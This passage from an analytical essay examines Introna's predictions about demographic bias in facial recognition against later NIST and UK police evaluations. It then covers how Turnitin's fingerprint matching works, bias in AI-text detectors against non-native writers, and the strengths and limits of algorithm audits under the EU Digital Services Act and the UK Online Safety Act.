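Introna and Wood's own explanation points towards the second row. In the gallery of eye distances, a stranger who measures 63 could be mistaken for any of three people, while one who measures 75 resembles nobody. A distinctive face should therefore protect its owner from mistaken identity, but not if the gallery contains many people from the same minority and the software is bad at telling them apart. A stranger who measures 70 could then be mistaken for any of several people at 69, 70 and 71. The risk depends on who is in the gallery and which faces the software can distinguish, neither of which can be inferred from the identification rate.

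In their longer report on the 2002 test, Phillips and colleagues broke down false accepts by sex. All eight systems were better at recognising men, but four wrongly accepted women more often than men, and the other four wrongly accepted men more often. Introna and Wood cited the shorter overview, which omits this result.

### What later tests measured

The best-known later study, *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018), tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time. Mistaking a woman for a man is a different error from mistaking her for another woman, so the study measured neither of the rates discussed above and could not confirm or refute Introna's argument. It did show how badly a commercial product could work for a group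 that its developers had neglected.

In 2019 Patrick Grother and two colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the comparison that Introna and Wood had lacked. They tested 189 algorithms and reported both missed matches and false positives. The rate of missed matches usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, while the rate of false positives often differed by a factor of ten to a hundred. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-matching software, cites the latter range as a reason to report errors separately for each group. False positives were generally more common among women than men, and among African and East Asian people than Eastern Europeans. However, several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces. This suggests that much depends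 on the faces developers use to train the software, and that no group's faces are inherently hard or easy to match.

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Britain, where police use live systems to scan passers-by against a watch list. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's system (NPL, 2023). Computer Weekly reported that at the lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, the system falsely matched significantly more Black people than white or Asian people.

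Errors are rare at a threshold of 0.6. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were wrong, and the false positive rate was 0.0003%. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that a trial by London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces, produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. Both false positive rates are far below Fresno's one in 750. But ten errors are too few to compare groups reliably, so the low total does not show that the system treats everyone equally.

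Introna had allowed for this kind of progress. *Facial Recognition Technology: A Survey of Policy and Implementation Issues* (Introna and Nissenbaum, 2010) distinguished between tasks for which the technology seemed ready, obstacles that better software or procedures might remove, and problems that looked intractable.

British police also run retrospective searches, in which they compare a picture of a suspect with custody photographs in the Police National Database. NPL (2025) evaluated the software for these searches, which comes from Cognitec, one of the three best performers in the 2002 test. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, when the software was used at a lower setting and the right person was not in the database, it returned a wrong person in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4%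 for men and 9.9% for women.

If police ran 1,000 such searches for each group, they would expect a wrong result in about 4 searches for Black men and 99 for Black women, and probably none or one for white people. After the test, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, admitted that on some settings the software was more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people, according to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025).

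### How Introna's predictions fared

Introna and Wood predicted that African Americans, Asians, dark-skinned people and older people would be most at risk of mistaken identity. Their prediction about race held for the police database, but their explanation did not. They thought minorities would set off alarms because their faces stood out. A false positive rate a hundred times higher suggests that the software has more trouble telling members of these groups apart.

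Introna and Wood did not predict the bias against women. Women were harder to identify in 2002, so by Introna and Wood's reasoning they should have been among the safer groups. The evidence on age is mixed. Grother and his colleagues found in 2019 that false positives were more common among both the oldest and the youngest adults. But Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe the police database's software as biased against young people, as well as women and ethnic minorities.

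Introna and Wood expected the bias to matter most after operators had demanded closer matches, but both British evaluations found a marked imbalance at lower threshold settings. Police pressure also ran counter to this expectation. Wilding and Boffey report that forces complained that a more accurate version of the software produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the version they knew to be biased.

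This is a better example of closure than the one in the 2004 paper. Officers had come to rely on a supply of leads, so they saw a correction as a loss. It is also less innocent, because the police forces had a more accurate alternative and argued against it, while the designers of the cash machine had not thought about blind customers.

Introna's claim that such systems are hard to scrutinise has held up well. *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (December 2025) records that the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. Measuring the bias required a laboratory with access to the software, and the regulator still relied on being told about it.

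In November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), the police inspectorate reported that some investigators did not know a search result was only a lead and needed further enquiries. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that a human check may not help because the software is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult cases that people cannot correct.

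These findings support the general claim that people defer to the software, but the more specific parts of the 2004 scenario remain untested. Researchers would need to find out whether operators trust an alarm more after someone raises the threshold, and whether they treat a doubtful match more harshly when the person is Black or Asian. Error rates don't show either, and the inspectors' findings were about investigators working through search results, who have more time than a guard at an airport.

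Introna and Wood's fear that guards would keep records of false positives is also unconfirmed, but the inspectors did find that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. A search can wrongly suggest only people whose pictures are in the database, so each of those photographs put someone at risk of a false match that they should not have faced.

In 2004 Introna and Wood called for more research on bias, studies of systems in use and a legal framework to prevent misuse. The Home Office said in 2025 that it had tested and bought a replacement algorithm with no statistically significant bias. But the inspectors reported in November 2026 that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. That month, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promised new laws and an independent watchdog. Unless the police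 have to give the watchdog their test results, it could be in the same position as the data protection regulator.

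## Plagiarism detection and the auditing of opaque algorithms

For his 2007 paper, Introna tested Turnitin, a commercial service that compares students' essays with a huge store of web pages, articles and earlier essays. The company keeps its matching method secret, so Introna couldn't read the code. Instead, he submitted copied passages and recorded which ones the service detected. It detected 47 of 103 passages, or 46%. In *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality*, Introna (2016) reports that universities and colleges submitted about 45 million texts to Turnitin in 2013.

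### Document fingerprints

Checking an essay character by character against every stored document would take far too long, so the program compares short summaries called fingerprints. Introna worked out the likely method from his own tests and from published algorithms of the same kind. The program removes spaces and formatting, then cuts the remaining string of characters into overlapping pieces. With five-character pieces, "the cat sat" becomes "theca", "hecat", "ecats" and so on. A hash function converts each piece into a number, and identical pieces always produce the same number. The program keeps a sample of these numbers as the document's fingerprint, which can be as small as 0.54% of the original. Two documents whose fingerprints share numbers probably share some text.

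One of the published methods Introna studied is winnowing, which Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken described in 2003. The program moves a window along the list of numbers and keeps the smallest number in each window. If each piece has $k$ characters and each window covers $w$ numbers, the program always finds a shared run of at least

$$t = w + k - 1$$

characters, because a run of that length fills a whole window, and both documents keep the same smallest number from it. It cannot find a run shorter than $k$. Between those two lengths, the result depends on which numbers it happened to keep.

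Turnitin's real settings are secret, but suppose that $k$ is 20 and $w$ is 21, so that $t$ is 40, and that words average five letters. A student who copies a page and replaces every fourth word leaves runs of three words, or 15 characters, and the program finds nothing. A student who replaces every tenth word has copied the same argument but leaves runs of 45 characters, and the program finds them all. Replacing every sixth word leaves runs of 25 characters, which the program may or may not find. This fits Introna's observation that a small change in the right place could hide a copied fragment, while heavier editing elsewhere might not.

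### Who gets caught

Introna's test showed that Turnitin missed many copied fragments and that detection depended on unbroken runs of words. He inferred from this that it would catch non-native speakers of English disproportionately, because fluent writers can "write over" a copied passage, while students with a smaller vocabulary and weaker grammar have to leave more of it intact. This is plausible, and he cites earlier research in which novices kept longer fragments of their sources. But he had compared passages, not groups of students, so he could not show whether non-native speakers were caught more often, or by how much.

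The follow-up work was about how students learn to write. In *Systems for the production of plagiarists?*, Hayes and Introna (2005) had argued that British universities could unwittingly turn international students into "plagiarists" by using detection software with the wrong assumptions. The two then ran a £215,000 project, with research in Greece, India and China, on the different expectations students bring. Lancaster University's summary of the project's influence, *Addressing the Inherent Biases in Automated Systems*, reports as a finding that the software disproportionately identifies cheats who are not native speakers. In 2016 Introna called this only "one potential outcome", which fits the evidence better. To test it directly, researchers could have native and non-native speakers rework the same copied passages, then compare how many Turnitin detects from each group.

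Suppose that 100 native speakers and 100 non-native speakers each copy a passage, and that 70 of the native speakers but only 40 of the non-native speakers rework it well enough to escape detection. Turnitin catches the other 30 native speakers and 60 non-native speakers. All of them copied something, so the unfairness is that more native speakers get away with it. Some of the students caught are beginners who stitched together other people's phrases while working out their own ideas. The software cannot distinguish them from students who meant to cheat, so better detection would make this problem worse by catching more of these beginners.

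### AI-text detectors

Researchers have found a similar pattern in software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) reports that seven such detectors wrongly classified more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, as AI-generated, but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders. False positives fell when the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and rose when they used it to simplify the American essays. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the results, the essays that all seven detectors got wrong had low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict their words.

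AI-text detectors work differently from Turnitin's matching software, so none of this confirms Introna's claim about that software. The matching software points to a source that a tutor can read. An AI-text detector relies on features of the writing, so, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes, it cannot provide evidence that anyone could check. The harm is also different, since a student whom the detector wrongly flags may have written every word.

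Non-native English is not a simple cause of these errors either, because editing by native speakers does not always reduce them. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, before and after native speakers had edited them. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rate ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. Editing cut one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%.

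Studies keep finding group differences. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a study in which sixteen systems more often labelled learners' essays as machine-written, but suggests that the conditions in which learners usually write may explain part of the effect. Turnitin, which also sells an AI-text detector, reported a significant difference only for texts under 300 words. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that detectors largely measure how typical a text is. If so, developers cannot fully remove the bias without also removing the signal the detectors depend on.

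The best commercial detectors make few false accusations overall. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a research summary from the University of Chicago, reports a near-zero error rate for one, Pangram, while open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. When Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages, two flagged none and the third flagged 19, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A detector that made no errors on 495 passages could still have a true error rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean 120 wrong accusations at a university with 20,000 essays. The passages were blog posts, fiction and scientific writing, so the results are weak evidence about essays by learners.

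### Four proposals

In his 2007 paper, Introna makes four proposals for keeping systems like Turnitin open to scrutiny and change. One is a continuing ethical archaeology, in which researchers keep uncovering the decisions built into a system after it is in use. A university could keep a set of reworked passages by native and non-native speakers, submit them to the software every year, and check what tutors did with the matches. But somebody has to fund this work indefinitely, and a university that has bought the software has little reason to look for faults in it.

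Transparent design would let people see what a system does. Turnitin gives each essay a similarity score, the percentage of its text that matches the database, and students struggle to interpret it. Introna quotes one who asked on a forum whether 57% meant trouble, and another who suspected that the reference list and cover page had raised the score. A professor preferred scores between 20% and 35%, because they usually indicated a well-referenced paper. The report could explain that the software detects only unbroken runs of matching text, and could separate quotations and references from unattributed text. But a student who learns that the minimum run is 20 characters can avoid detection by copying in runs of 19.

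Engaging design requires users to exercise judgement instead of accepting a result. The software could hide the overall score until the tutor had opened every match and marked it as a quotation, a reference, a stock phrase or unacknowledged copying. At half a minute a match, 200 essays with ten matches each would take nearly 17 hours, and a busy tutor would be tempted to click through without judging each match.

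Introna also wants designers to build values into the devices. If a university cares more about learning than punishment, the software could show students their matches and let them revise before the tutor sees anything. Some universities already allow this. But Introna found that students had come to think of good writing as text the software cannot match, and Turnitin sold a service called WriteCheck, at $7.95 a paper, that let them check in advance. Beginners can use this feature to fix missing citations, but cheats can also use it to hide them. Somebody also has to decide which values to build in, and Introna has no agreed list like Brey's to start from.

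### Disclosure and auditing

Accounting firms, regulators and academics have developed another way to examine opaque systems, the algorithm audit. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) describe a form in which auditors check the behaviour of a person, an organisation or a system against ethical principles chosen beforehand. An organisation can take these principles from published guidelines or write its own. Mökander and colleagues say that whether such an audit is good depends on the values and intentions behind it.

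Suppose a university audits Turnitin against the criterion that it should detect copying by native and non-native speakers equally often. If the software detects 45 of 100 copied passages from each group, it passes. A researcher doing a disclosive study would also ask who chose that criterion, whether any international students took part, and why the university treats a beginner's patchwork as an offence. An auditor who only compared detection rates would not reach that last question. Introna's answer was that fees and league tables had turned the essay into a kind of commodity that students exchange for credit, so copying came to look like fraud. Other explanations are possible, such as the university's wish to know what a student can do.

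The two approaches overlap somewhat. Mökander and colleagues want auditors to identify whichever values a system contains and to start a debate among its developers and managers, which resembles the first stage of Brey's method. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander and Axente (2021) distinguish audits that compare a system with a standard from those in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how it works. The second kind is closer to Introna's approach.

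Yurrita, Murray-Rust and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems*, object that auditors concentrate on what they can quantify and rely on machine-learning specialists. They propose that people with different interests in a system negotiate the criteria for assessing it. This addresses much of Introna's concern, but organisers can invite only the people they know about. LunarStorm's administrators, for instance, could not have invited parents they didn't know were using the message feature.

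A broad audit also depends on which categories its designers choose. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) assembled more than 200,000 samples to test AI-text detectors for bias by demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning and topic. They found consistent disparities in four open-source detectors. None of their categories covers the conditions in which people wrote, though *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* suggests that these conditions partly explain such differences.

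### What outsiders and insiders can find

Auditors can learn different things from testing a system, reading its code and reviewing how an organisation built it. Introna tested plagiarism detection from outside, using 103 fragments. This method needs nobody's permission and shows what a system does with known inputs. It doesn't show why the system does it or what people do with the output, and the company can change the system the next day.

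With the code, an auditor could find the length of the pieces and the window, which Introna could only guess at. But he argues that reading code is not enough, both because programs can be very long (Windows Vista reportedly had 50 million lines) and because code doesn't show what people use it for. In his example, a sorting program of about twenty lines, one line compares two numbers in order to swap them. The program swaps them in order to sort a list, and somebody sorts the list in order to give the person at the top an award, which appears nowhere in the code. Similarly, an auditor could not learn from Turnitin's code that a particular department calls students to a hearing when they score above 25%.

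Reviewing the development process can fill part of this gap. Auditors can examine the original requirements, the options that designers rejected and whom they consulted. Mökander and colleagues note that most serious failures of automated systems come from faulty requirements, not coding errors. However, documents record only what somebody thought about. No minutes would show that the cash machine excluded blind customers, because nobody decided to exclude them. To find such an exclusion, an auditor has to start with the people outside the bank.

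### Audits required by law

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 makes some of this compulsory for the largest online platforms and search engines. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to fundamental rights and democratic processes, and undergo an outside audit every year. The Act also lets approved researchers obtain data through a regulator to study those risks.

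Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, found that the audited company is the first to propose the benchmarks. Auditors who have reservations about them can still conclude "positive with comments". They may also leave out elements they could not audit, provided they explain why. Terzis and colleagues fear that auditors will use this exemption to avoid the questions about society that are hardest to standardise, and that the four biggest accounting firms, which also audit these companies' finances, will dominate the work. The incentives they describe are real, but they based this forecast on the wording of the rules and on what companies had asked for, not on a record of completed audits.

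A search company could pass its audit without anyone asking about the community services page that its crawler never fetched. If the company's benchmark is to act on 95% of reports of illegal content within a day, it passes when the auditors confirm that it acted on 96%. An approved researcher could ask about the page, but she would first have to persuade the regulator that unfetched pages are a systemic risk. The law therefore leaves some room for disclosure, mostly in the part about data access.

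Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is narrower. It requires companies to assess risks from illegal content and risks to children, and it lets the regulator, Ofcom, order a report from a "skilled person", though Ofcom expects to do this mainly in serious cases. As passed, the Act gave researchers no comparable right to data and only required Ofcom to report on their access to it. Both laws cover online platforms and search services, so neither would open Turnitin to outside scrutiny.

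### Is transparency enough?

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the whole approach in *Seeing without knowing*, which sets out ten limits of transparency as an ideal. People can see a system without understanding it, or understand it without being able to govern it, though they tend to assume otherwise. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue in *Transparent to whom?* that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. Even a critical audience may be powerless. British police forces knew that one version of their face-matching software was biased and lobbied to keep using it.

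In 2016 Introna agreed that openness is important but thought that its advocates attribute too much agency to the algorithm and too little to the practices around it. Universities could publish every detail of Turnitin's code and still teach students that good writing is whatever passes the check. Packer (2026) similarly argues that such services change what counts as authorship. Introna therefore thinks disclosure has to cover the rules, habits and institutions that make a score matter, and that whoever governs these will need governing too. This answers the charge that he confuses seeing with governing, but it leads to an endless series of overseers, and he doesn't say which of them should have the power to make a company or a university change its practices.

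His own project suggests that disclosure works when it reaches people who already have some of that power. Lancaster University credits the research with less punitive plagiarism policies at ten or more universities. Southern Illinois University, for example, told staff to expect some unintended patchwork from students and to allow time for revision. At Concordia University in Montreal, the students' union used the research to campaign for fairer treatment of students accused of plagiarism. Turnitin did not have to reveal or change any code for this to happen. However, Lancaster was describing its own influence, and it counted policies and workshops rather than students who avoided unfair penalties.
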